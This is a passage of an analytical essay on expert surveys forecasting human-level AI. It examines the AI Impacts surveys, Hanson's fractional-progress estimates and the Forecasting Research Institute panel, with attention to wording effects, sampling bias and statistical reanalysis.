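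That is a good argument about the risk figure, but it doesn't apply to the dates, because how dangerous researchers think HLMI is doesn't determine when they expect it. A researcher can believe, for example, that HLMI is very dangerous but a century away. Grace and colleagues do not report HLMI dates by how much thought respondents had given the subject, but anyone could make that comparison using the anonymised data they have published.

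Even on risk, the published figures for this comparison conflict. One table in the paper shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Another gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more about it. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the median must also be above 10%, so either at least one table is wrong or the tables describe different groups.

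### How the dates moved

These are the combined forecasts from the three surveys:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the one for FAOL moved 26 years later. Respondents in 2022 also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys. The FAOL dates are based on about 100 answers in 2016 and 200 in 2022, so part of that change may be due to chance.

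Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, a drop of about 35% in each case. Relative to the length of the waits, opinion about jobs therefore changed about as much as opinion about tasks, even though the FAOL date moved 48 years closer and the HLMI date only 13.

The shift is too large to be due to chance. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, a comparison that trimmed extreme answers found that the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 17. The addition of four venues in 2023 doesn't explain the shift either. That year's respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave an HLMI date within three months of everyone else's, although their FAOL dates differed by six years.

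The 2022 survey ended in August, before ChatGPT was released, and the next one took place in October 2023. Researchers had good reason to change their minds in between, so a forecast that moves this much isn't necessarily a poor one. But the shift does show that any forecast from these surveys can become outdated within a year or two.

### Why a good sample can give an unstable date

Wording is a bigger problem than change over time, because it affects the answers of people surveyed in the same month with the same evidence. Asking for years and asking for probabilities produce different results across the whole forecast curve. According to figures in Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

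The contrast is even sharper for full automation of labor (FAOL). People who gave years estimated a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70 years. People who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at only 10%, and their median for the next ten years was zero.

Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have had nearly the same beliefs. The gap may arise because people have to imagine the event happening to name a year for a 90% chance, but can just write a low number when asked for a probability. Respondents may also take the years given in the question as a hint about what range of answers is reasonable.

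The headline year of 2047 averages both versions, so it depends partly on the survey's design. It would have been 2040 if everyone had been asked for years, and 2057 if everyone had been asked for probabilities.

Better sampling cannot solve this. For an average of $n$ independent answers,

$$\text{expected squared error}=(b_{\text{sample}}+b_{\text{wording}})^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b_{\text{sample}}$ is the error from who answers, $b_{\text{wording}}$ is the error that the wording causes in everyone's answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual answers. A perfectly representative sample makes $b_{\text{sample}}$ zero, and a large one makes the last term small. With 850 people per version and a standard deviation of 40 years, the random error is only about 1.4 years. The error from the wording stays the same however many people answer.

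The narrow confidence bands in the paper's charts can mislead. They show how precisely the survey measures the average answer to these particular questions, not how closely researchers agree or how accurate the average is likely to be.

### Tasks and occupations

If the 69-year gap between the 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from the wording of the questions, it is the largest wording effect in the survey. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

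The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about FAOL first gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last that machines could take over, and gave a date for that too. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, which are similar to their own. They had therefore just been thinking about a very hard case when they reached the question about FAOL.

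The date for "all occupations" depends on the last occupation to be automated, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the date for "every task" depends on the last task in the same way. The respondents also put the automation of a single job, AI researcher, later than HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can do all of an AI researcher's tasks. This suggests that people give later dates when they think about jobs than when they think about tasks, even if only one job is involved. They may picture a job as including responsibility, trust and dealing with colleagues, but not think of these when asked about tasks.

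To help explain the gap, AI Impacts could ask some people about HLMI after the questions on individual jobs, and others about FAOL without those questions. If the gap shrank, the order of the questions would account for at least part of it.

### Adamczewski's single date

People who write about the survey mostly give the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both and none gave only the FAOL date. AI Impacts had already acknowledged in its first post on the previous survey, *2022 ai expert survey results*, that the headline date "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL.

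Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question. He pooled all the individual curves and repeated randomly chosen FAOL answers so that both versions had equal weight. He replaced the original gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three points. For each year, he then took the median of the individual probabilities instead of the mean.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
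|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published date. The last column is odder, because the combined date for an 80% chance is earlier than both of the dates it combines. This happens because the median ignores how extreme the minority's answers are; pooling alone couldn't cause it. Suppose three people put the chance of FAOL by some year at 0%, 10% and 80%. The mean is 30% and the median is 10%. For a year decades later, they put the chance at 20%, 90% and 100%, so the mean is 70% and the median is 90%. The median starts lower and ends higher, so it makes the group look more certain about the date than the mean does.

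That matters a great deal for FAOL, because opinion is split. For years around 2080 to 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, and no single curve describes both. In the combined results, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Yet when the 2023 survey asked people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% of those who answered said "a lot".

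Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and moderate confidence in combining the two questions. His best argument for combining them is that Grace and colleagues already do the same with the questions about years and about probabilities, whose answers also disagree. But averaging two wordings gives the right date only if one is too early by about as much as the other is too late, and nobody knows whether it is. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 isn't a date for either. Reporting 2073 is still fairer than reporting 2047 alone, though giving both original dates would tell readers more.

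### Two other surveys of published researchers

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019, inviting 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About 20% (524) took part. They gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, under a slightly different definition. Surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022 produced dates within a year of one another, before the jump in 2023. This agreement is only weak evidence that the dates were accurate, since the same wording can push answers in the same direction each time.

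Zhang and colleagues also recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey, which avoids comparing different people, but the group was too small to measure the average change in forecasts precisely. If the changes in individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 years, the average change would have a margin of error of nearly six years. These 49 people had also agreed to answer twice, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most.

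O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2025. According to AI Impacts, their survey had 53% more respondents than the 2023 survey, which implies about 4,250, but only 4% of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts also says that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to contact, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and reported no effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts was comparing a rival survey with its own, so it may have been too critical.

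If the figures are right, the extra respondents are worth very little, because they reduce an already small random error by only about a fifth. The lower response rate raises the largest possible non-response bias from 48 years to 98, assuming forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years. The true bias could be close to zero in both surveys, but readers of the 2023 survey have some evidence about who did not respond.

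### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Critics often point to the organisers' links with AI safety. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. The invitation named some of the researchers and their affiliations, and it linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to answer, and says that a few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had been invited. But it says that such people are a small part of the field, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce this bias.

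In 2022, AI Impacts also tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and with no logo. All got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. This suggests that the logo made little difference, but the evidence is limited because the team was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Recognition of the survey may also be a growing problem, since the paper on the 2016 survey was one of the most discussed of 2017 and many researchers have been invited more than once.

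The 15% response rate is a weaker objection. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. By that standard 15% is good, but a normal rate for a large survey can still leave a biased sample, and the comparison with non-respondents is a better defence. As a further test, AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the additional respondents hold different views. If higher payment brought in many people who gave later dates, the existing average would be too early.

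The objection that AI researchers have no special skill in forecasting is the hardest to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely accept it. They point out that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong, and that the effects of question wording also make the averages less reliable. They add that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate, but this requires people's errors to differ and cancel out, which doesn't happen when a shared wording or outlook biases everyone in the same direction. AI Impacts also replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated assumptions of a few officials.

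### RAND's assessment

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 review for RAND, similarly list framing effects, possible selection of optimists and the lack of any track record as the main weaknesses of expert surveys. They also rated the robustness of various signals about AI timelines, giving "low" to specific dates, whether from surveys or other methods, and "high" to the general shift towards earlier dates.

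Some of the review's supporting evidence is wrong. The review repeats the claim that expert predictions look just like those of non-experts, which came from the misread spreadsheet column. It also applies Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI to the 2023 survey, which makes the 69-year gap look like the time between AI being able to do most jobs and all jobs. Language models did most of the drafting, and researchers checked the facts. The low rating for specific dates doesn't depend on either mistake, because the framing effects alone justify it.

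The high rating for the shift is more debatable. Sarma and colleagues base it on expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, which they call independent methods and which have all moved the same way. But the people behind all three had watched the same new AI systems appear, and Sarma and colleagues also warn that shared social networks can lead to shared errors. The AI Impacts surveys are solid evidence that researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023, but not that they were right to.

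## Asking specialists how far their own subfield has come

Rewording a question about the future can shift AI researchers' predicted dates by decades. In *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post, Robin Hanson asked about past progress instead. Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked people with 20 years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He then assumed that the remaining progress would continue at the same rate. The answers he collected imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while a larger survey with a similar question implies 36 years.

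### From a share to a date

If a subfield covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $t$ years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes $t/f$ years. Subtracting the years already spent gives

$$\text{years left}=\frac{t}{f}-t$$

If a specialist thinks their subfield has come 5% of the way to human-level performance in 20 years, the rest would take another 380 years at the same rate. An answer of 10% implies another 180 years, and 20% implies another 80. The percentages measure progress from where the subfield stood 20 years ago.

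Fractional-progress questions are attractive because people know their past better than their future. Someone who has worked on machine translation for 20 years remembers how badly it worked at the start, but has no such knowledge of the next 20 years. Hanson called the result an "outside view" calculation, one that extrapolates from a past record rather than from imagined future steps. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that extrapolating from similar cases also helps to correct the planning fallacy.

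The weakness is that small differences in the share produce large differences in the date. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds 100 years to the wait, and answering 6% subtracts 67. It's hard to believe anyone can judge a subfield's progress to the nearest percentage point, particularly when nobody has agreed what the other 95% consists of.

### The answers Hanson collected

Hanson added answers to his post until 2017. The table applies the arithmetic above to each answer, counting from the year he recorded it.

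| Subfield | Year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in AI (a few conference attendees) | 2012 | 5–10% | 180–380 | Steady |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 | Steady |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 | Steady |
| Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | – |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 | – |
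| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 | – |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Early human vision | 2014 | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| No particular subfield | 2015 | 5% | 380 | – |
| Big data analysis | 2015 | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| Constraint satisfaction | 2016 | Already past human level | 0 | – |
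| Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| Human-understandable explanation | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | – |

The median of 372 years comes from AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020). It exactly matches the wait implied by Melanie Mitchell's answer on analogical reasoning. Her answer of 5% in 2012 implied another 380 years, and eight of those had passed by 2020.

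People in neighbouring subfields sometimes disagreed completely. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both thought that constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in a timetable) had reached human level at least 20 years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, thought her subfield had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. Perhaps Faltings and Kautz were thinking of solving a problem already written down, while Rossi included working out what the problem is. On language, Claire Cardie's estimate of 20% and Kautz's of 10% are close, but they imply dates for human level a century apart.

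The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists one respondent who saw progress speeding up. The table on the same page lists four, along with three who saw a steady pace and two who saw a slowdown. The summary was right when the page first appeared in December 2014, but three of the four answers came later and nobody seems to have updated the summary.

Those three people all said that the acceleration had occurred within the previous two to five years. So the steady pace that respondents reported in 2012 may have been accurate at the time but soon out of date.

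### Hanson's influence on the result

Hanson made his own estimate before collecting most of the others. He was already working on probability in AI in 1991, when that was unusual. In 2012 he went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI and guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. A few other veterans there roughly agreed. Hanson published his estimate and theirs in the same post and wrote that he suspected they were typical.

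Everyone Hanson asked after that post could have read it. People who hear a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, and nine of the 15 entries fall within Hanson's own range. He collected the answers in conversation, at workshops, private events and after talks. He didn't publish the exact words he used or say whether anyone declined to answer. Grace wondered whether he "somehow inspires modesty or agreement in his audience".

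Respondents probably weren't just agreeing with Hanson, because the other six entries range from under 0.5% to past human level. But three of the six show even slower progress than he reported, and a person who privately thought 15% might still have said 10% to someone who had just suggested 5%.

Hanson was also not a neutral interviewer, because a distant date suited his own work. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which people copy human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. The book relies on the estimate of two to four centuries that he got by asking specialists about their own subfields. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and he had published the 2012 figure long before the book came out.

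Hanson's choice of people determined which subfields his survey covered. Deep learning, reinforcement learning, speech recognition and computer vision all appear in the later AI Impacts survey, but none has its own entry in Hanson's table. (The vision researcher in the table studies human sight.) Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but AI Impacts couldn't turn this into a percentage.

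The missing subfields include some of the fastest-moving ones of that decade. If Hanson had found four more specialists who each thought their subfield had come halfway in 20 years, the median would have dropped from 372 years to about 176. He would have needed about a dozen such specialists to bring it down to a decade or two. His choice of subfields could therefore easily have doubled the median, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference by itself.

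His background in probability had even less direct effect on the median. Only the conference entry comes from that area, and removing it changes the median by about a year. His choice of subfields also could not distort what any one person said about their own, so Mitchell's 5% is evidence about analogical reasoning regardless of whom else he asked.

In 2013 Hanson clarified that he wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived of it 20 years earlier. This is sensible, because anyone who picks fields with hindsight will pick the ones that succeeded. But it also excludes fields that have emerged since, which is a serious omission if much of the progress happens in new fields.

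### The same question in larger surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts asked some of the machine learning researchers in its survey of conference authors a version of the question. It asked which area they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and how far, in percent, it had come in that time towards "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those of 100% or more.

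| Group in the 2016 survey | People | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Broad fields, such as "machine learning" | 69 | 32 years |
| Narrow fields, such as "robotics" | 70 | 44 years |

The broad and narrow groups total 139 people, but AI Impacts used answers from 107, so either a count is wrong or some people are in both groups.

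The overall result matches one of the direct forecasts from the same survey. Respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI had a median of 40 years from 2016, which is also 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts notes that answers to its other questions about HLMI agreed less well with this result. Because the direct forecasts were decades apart, one of them was fairly likely to land near the extrapolated date, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

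Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years in 2023, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL) when they asked directly. The formula in their appendix gives the total time from when a person started in the field, without subtracting the years already worked. If they calculated the 19 years that way, the remaining wait for a typical respondent with five years in the field is perhaps 14 years.

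### Why veterans imply later dates

When AI Impacts compared its 2016 result with Hanson's, he replied by email that he had only surveyed people with at least 20 years in a field, and suggested trying the same restriction. AI Impacts did, and the median rose from 36 years to 142, which reduced the ratio between the two surveys from about ten to under three. His objection was a good one, but the evidence for it comes from only eight people.

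Veterans' answers could imply a longer wait than newcomers' even if veterans are no more pessimistic. In a hypothetical subfield where progress doubles every five years, the last four five-year periods brought gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, leaving the subfield 85 points short of human level. A veteran has seen 15 points of progress in 20 years, or 0.75 a year, and at that rate the rest would take 113 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 8 points, or 1.6 a year, which implies 53 years. Both describe the history correctly, but if progress keeps doubling, both estimates are far too long, because the subfield will reach human level in about 13 years.

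Most researchers say progress has sped up. In 2016, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 10% said the first half. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023.

Acceleration probably can't explain the whole difference in the 2016 survey, however. If newcomers had typically worked for five years and veterans for 20, the veterans' implied wait could be at most four times as long, even if all the progress had come in the last five years. Measured from 2016, the implied wait was 146 years for veterans and 28 for newcomers, or just over five times as long. This is only a rough check, because the groups worked in different subfields and nobody has published their typical lengths of service.

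AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. A researcher who has experienced only one period of success hasn't seen an earlier one end. People are also more likely to join a subfield when it is doing well, so a disproportionate share of newcomers will have started in booming subfields. Their reports could be accurate for those subfields but too optimistic for AI as a whole.

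In the 2023 survey, time in the field made no significant difference to direct forecasts of HLMI dates. If long experience simply made people pessimistic, it should have made those forecasts later too. The lack of a difference is slight evidence that the veterans' late dates have more to do with the period they were averaging over than with a general disbelief in AI.

The remaining gap between 142 and 372 years looks smaller when converted back into shares of the distance covered. For someone with exactly 20 years' experience, the veterans' median in 2016 corresponds to about 12%, compared with the 5% that Hanson's respondents most often gave. The difference of seven percentage points could have several causes.

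The 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, so it missed subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which Hanson had included. Surveying only machine learning researchers during a machine learning boom will make progress in AI as a whole look faster than it is, unless machine learning turns out to be the only subfield that matters.

Wording may have mattered too. Respondents in 2016 were thinking of human ability at "the tasks studied in this area", while Hanson's were thinking of human-level abilities in the subfield more generally. Researchers tend to study tasks on which they can make progress, so a robotics researcher could reasonably think that machines are halfway to matching people at the grasping tasks in published papers but 1% of the way to matching a human hand.

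The difference between broad and narrow fields is harder to explain. People who answered for a broad field implied a date 12 years earlier than people who answered for a narrow one. Their date ought to have been later, because machine learning as a whole should reach human level only once its parts have. People who answered "machine learning" may have been thinking of its most famous successes, while those who answered "robotics" may have been thinking of the robots they worked with.

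### The assumption of constant progress

The formula gives a correct date only if progress continues at its past average rate. Comparing the 2016 and 2023 surveys is a crude test of this. In 2016 the median wait was 40 years, so at a constant rate it should have been about 33 by 2023. The 2023 answers implied 19 or fewer. Part of the drop could come from a change in who answered, since a group with less experience would imply a shorter wait, but accelerating progress would also shorten it.

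Respondents may also have understood "constant" differently from Hanson. Grace suggested that some might regard steady exponential growth as steady progress and so report no acceleration. Suppose a subfield has come 5% of the way and the share covered doubles every ten years. It would reach 100% in about 43 years, while the formula gives 380.

What drove the progress also matters. The computing power available to AI researchers grew enormously in the two decades before 2012, at a rough guess by a factor of a thousand. At that rate, another 372 years would multiply it by about $10^{56}$, far beyond any physical limit. Human-level AI surely doesn't need that much, since evolution produced human brains with far less. So either the later stages need much less extra computing power than the earlier ones did, in which case progress will accelerate, or the main obstacle is something other than computing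 power.

Someone who thinks the obstacle is a shortage of ideas can take the second option and keep the long timeline, because ideas might arrive at a steady rate however fast computers become. The formula could also give dates that are too early if progress depends on exponential growth in spending or computing power, since progress could slow when that growth ends. AI Impacts therefore thought the veterans' longer estimates might be the better guide if the recent acceleration proved unrepresentative.

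### The assumption about the median subfield

Even a perfect forecast for every subfield wouldn't give a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts assumed that it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but there is no technical reason to choose the median. In Hanson's table, a fifth of the entries imply a wait of 80 years or less, four-fifths imply 380 or less, and the slowest implies nearly 4,000. If human-level AI means doing every task, as in the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, the date should depend on the slowest subfield. Hanson argued in his book that a broadly capable AI would probably need human-level abilities in most subfields, and so would take longer than the two to four centuries he estimated for half of them.

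Specialists' answers could also make human-level AI seem further away than it is. Grace and colleagues point out that some research areas are defined by an outcome, such as speech recognition, and others by a method, such as reinforcement learning. Speech recognition has to work before machines can do everything people can, but reinforcement learning doesn't if another method works instead. If a few methods succeed spectacularly, human-level AI could arrive while most method-based areas are still far from human level. Even accurate answers from researchers in those areas would then have had almost no bearing on when it arrived.

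Some subfields important for human-level AI may also not exist yet, as AI Impacts notes, and nobody can report progress in a field without researchers. For example, no subfield in Hanson's table covers the ability to keep track of a project for several months.

Grace and colleagues still see some value in the projections. They argue that it would be surprising if most researchers saw their own field reaching human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole. This seems reasonable when fields advance mainly through their own work, but much less so when progress comes from outside.

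### General-purpose models

Much of the recent progress in many subfields has come from outside them. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and said 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem was. General-purpose models can now describe videos, and their developers didn't get there by gradually improving that system.

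A general-purpose model is a single system trained on a large and varied collection of data. Training it on more data with more computing power tends to improve many abilities together. People now use the same language model to translate, tutor, draw analogies, look up facts and explain an answer. These tasks involve at least five of the subfields in Hanson's table. In 2012, a specialist in any of the five could have described the subfield's past progress correctly and still had no reason to expect a method from outside to overtake the subfield's own methods.

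This invalidates the extrapolation for two reasons. A subfield's past progress shows how fast its own methods improved, but it is little help in predicting when a general method will arrive. The subfields also no longer progress independently, so 15 answers aren't 15 separate pieces of evidence about the future. If one breakthrough can advance ten subfields in the same few years, the wait for the median subfield may be barely longer than the wait for the fastest of the ten.

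The result can be far off, as it was for language. At the average rate that Kautz reported in 2016, the subfield would have come about 15% of the way by 2026. That is very hard to reconcile with models that hold long conversations and write competent essays on almost any subject. Kautz also told Hanson that progress in language had sped up noticeably over the previous five years, but the formula didn't account for this.

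Extrapolation may be more reliable for physical skills, because a model can't learn to grip a wet glass only by reading about it, and data from robots is scarcer than text. But the same approach could spread to robotics, and then a grasping specialist's estimate from 2014 would turn out wrong, as the estimates for language did.

### Specialists in other technologies

Studies of other technologies mostly find that specialists are too optimistic about their own topic, although the late dates in Hanson's survey might suggest the opposite. Tichy, for example, found that experts who rated their own knowledge more highly were more optimistic in Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The top-rated experts in business were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was and the prospects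 of leading the market.

But Tichy's experts were judging the future of a technology, while Hanson's were judging its past. Both results make sense if specialists are optimistic about the future and sober about the past. The same person could say that human-level AI is 30 years away and that their subfield has come 5% of the way in 20 years, without noticing that the two answers conflict. Grace gave this as one possible reason for the gap between direct forecasts and Hanson's results. Another was that both questions are so difficult that the answers are meaningless.

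Tichy also found that the optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. Human-level AI would be highly pioneering, so the bias may be weaker for it than his overall result suggests. He concluded that self-rated knowledge is an acceptable way to pick experts, but that a panel should mix top specialists with people who know less about the topic or work in other kinds of organisation. Hanson's rule of 20 years' experience instead limits the sample to long-standing specialists.

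Specialists can also miss important developments in their own field. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016), a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, describes a study of how well oncologists judged new cancer drugs over five years. The oncologists were good at spotting drugs that wouldn't have much impact, but missed 37% of those that needed official guidance. AI specialists could similarly be right about most methods but miss the most important one.

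Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues suggest a reason for such mistakes. They checked the results of a foresight exercise five years later and found both false positives and false negatives. They blamed these on experts' inability to reason systematically in abstract or "functional" terms, which roughly means thinking about what a technology does rather than how it currently works. This explanation fits the AI subfields well, since a knowledge representation specialist who is asked about progress will naturally think of databases of facts and rules rather than every possible way to make a machine know things.

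Specialists with the same expertise can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the technology. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, a Delphi survey about automating housework, male experts from the UK were notably optimistic and male experts from Japan notably pessimistic. The researchers suggest that this reflects who does the housework in Japan, but they warn that the sample was too small to generalise to all AI experts and that other factors, such as age, could explain the differences. A survey of only one of these groups would have produced a quite different forecast.

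### How an author's research focus gets into a survey

Hanson's influence on his survey's results is unusually easy to see, because he wrote down where he met people and what he thought beforehand. Authors can also shape the results of more formal surveys.

The most obvious source of selection bias is personal contacts. Researchers know people who share their interests, and they poll whoever is easy to reach, as other organisers have done with guests at their own conferences. A sampling frame removes the personal connection, but someone still has to choose the list. When AI Impacts chose two machine learning conferences in 2016, it left out most of the people Hanson had talked to. That choice was defensible, and it probably shortened the implied wait for human-level AI more than any personal acquaintance could have.

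The author also decides how to divide AI into fields. An author who studies reasoning may list analogy, planning and knowledge representation as three fields and machine learning as one, while an author who works on machine learning may list five kinds of it and put everything else under "other". If the final date depends on the median field, the first list gives more weight to reasoning and the second to machine learning, even if every specialist gives the same answer to both authors.

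The influence of definitions is harder to see. An author who thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills will naturally measure progress field by field and wait for most fields to finish. Hanson's approach fits this view. An author who expects one general method to produce all the skills may consider that question pointless and ask when the method will work. The two authors would get different dates partly because they had built different theories of AI into their surveys.

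The headline date also depends on how the question is worded. Asking about the past 20 years covers more slow early progress than asking about the five years a typical respondent in 2023 had worked. "Human level abilities" is a higher bar than human level at the tasks people study. There are good arguments for each choice, but a reader who sees only the headline date can't tell how much it depends on these choices. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* shows how researchers can study such choices. It puts 16 surveys of 169 energy experts on a common scale to estimate how expert selection and survey design affected the answers.

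Something similar would be fairly easy to do for fractional-progress questions. Researchers could ask each veteran about both the last five years and the last 20, to separate the effect of experience from that of the period. They could mention Hanson's 5–10% estimate to a random half of the respondents to see whether it influences their answers. Grace also proposed comparing the two styles of question on predictions that people can check sooner. A group of speech or robotics specialists could estimate how much of the distance to a specific, measurable goal their field had covered, and say directly when they expected the field to reach it. Within a few years, it would be clear which answer was closer.

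## The same questions put to experts, trained forecasters and the public

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public about once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asking all three groups the same questions. The experts and superforecasters mostly agree, the public expects slower progress, and an expert's profession makes little difference to their forecasts. Two groups outside the panel, Anthropic's staff and users of the forecasting site Metaculus, seem to expect much faster progress, though they answered different questions.

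### How people get onto the panel

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute wanted experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". It invited highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, people who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes. It also invited the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential figures in AI. Invitees' recommendations led to 172 more invitations.

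The experts are a handpicked sample, though the institute published its selection criteria. It drew names at random from some of its longer lists, but its staff chose which lists to use.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 339 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Where they came from | Lists of prominent people, plus recommendations | A company's list of highly accurate forecasters | Mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier online studies |
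| Fee per survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |

The institute also pays prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Superforecasters spend about twice as long on each survey as the experts do, for half the fee. If they turn out to be more accurate, the reason may be effort as well as talent.

The expert lists held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The other 59 experts presumably came mostly through recommendations. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years, non-response could bias the results by up to 73 years at a 7% response rate. For the superforecasters, the limit is about 7 years, because 60 of the 67 invited took part.

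Some kinds of expert were more likely to take part than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good and often with the risks of AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. When the institute gave the first group's answers less weight and the second group's more, its main results hardly changed.

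These two distortions probably push AGI dates in opposite directions. If people with ties to effective altruism and laboratory staff both expected AGI 20 years sooner than everyone else, having too many of the first group would make the average date 2.8 years too early, and having too few laboratory staff would make it 2 years too late. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as enjoying answering forecasting questions every month. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, then by only 4%, so those who remain presumably like the work.

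### The 2026 question about AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists about AGI, defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens.

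According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster and the median expert both put the probability at 80%, but the superforecaster gave 2047 as the year and the expert gave 2050. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The conditional form has an advantage over Müller and Bostrom's approach, which left people who answered "never" out of the medians. A panelist who doubts that AGI will arrive this century can say so in the first answer and still give a sensible date in the second. But quoting only the date leaves out that doubt. When both answers are combined, the experts give AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. They would therefore reach a 50% chance around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the conditional date, which is the one most readers will remember.

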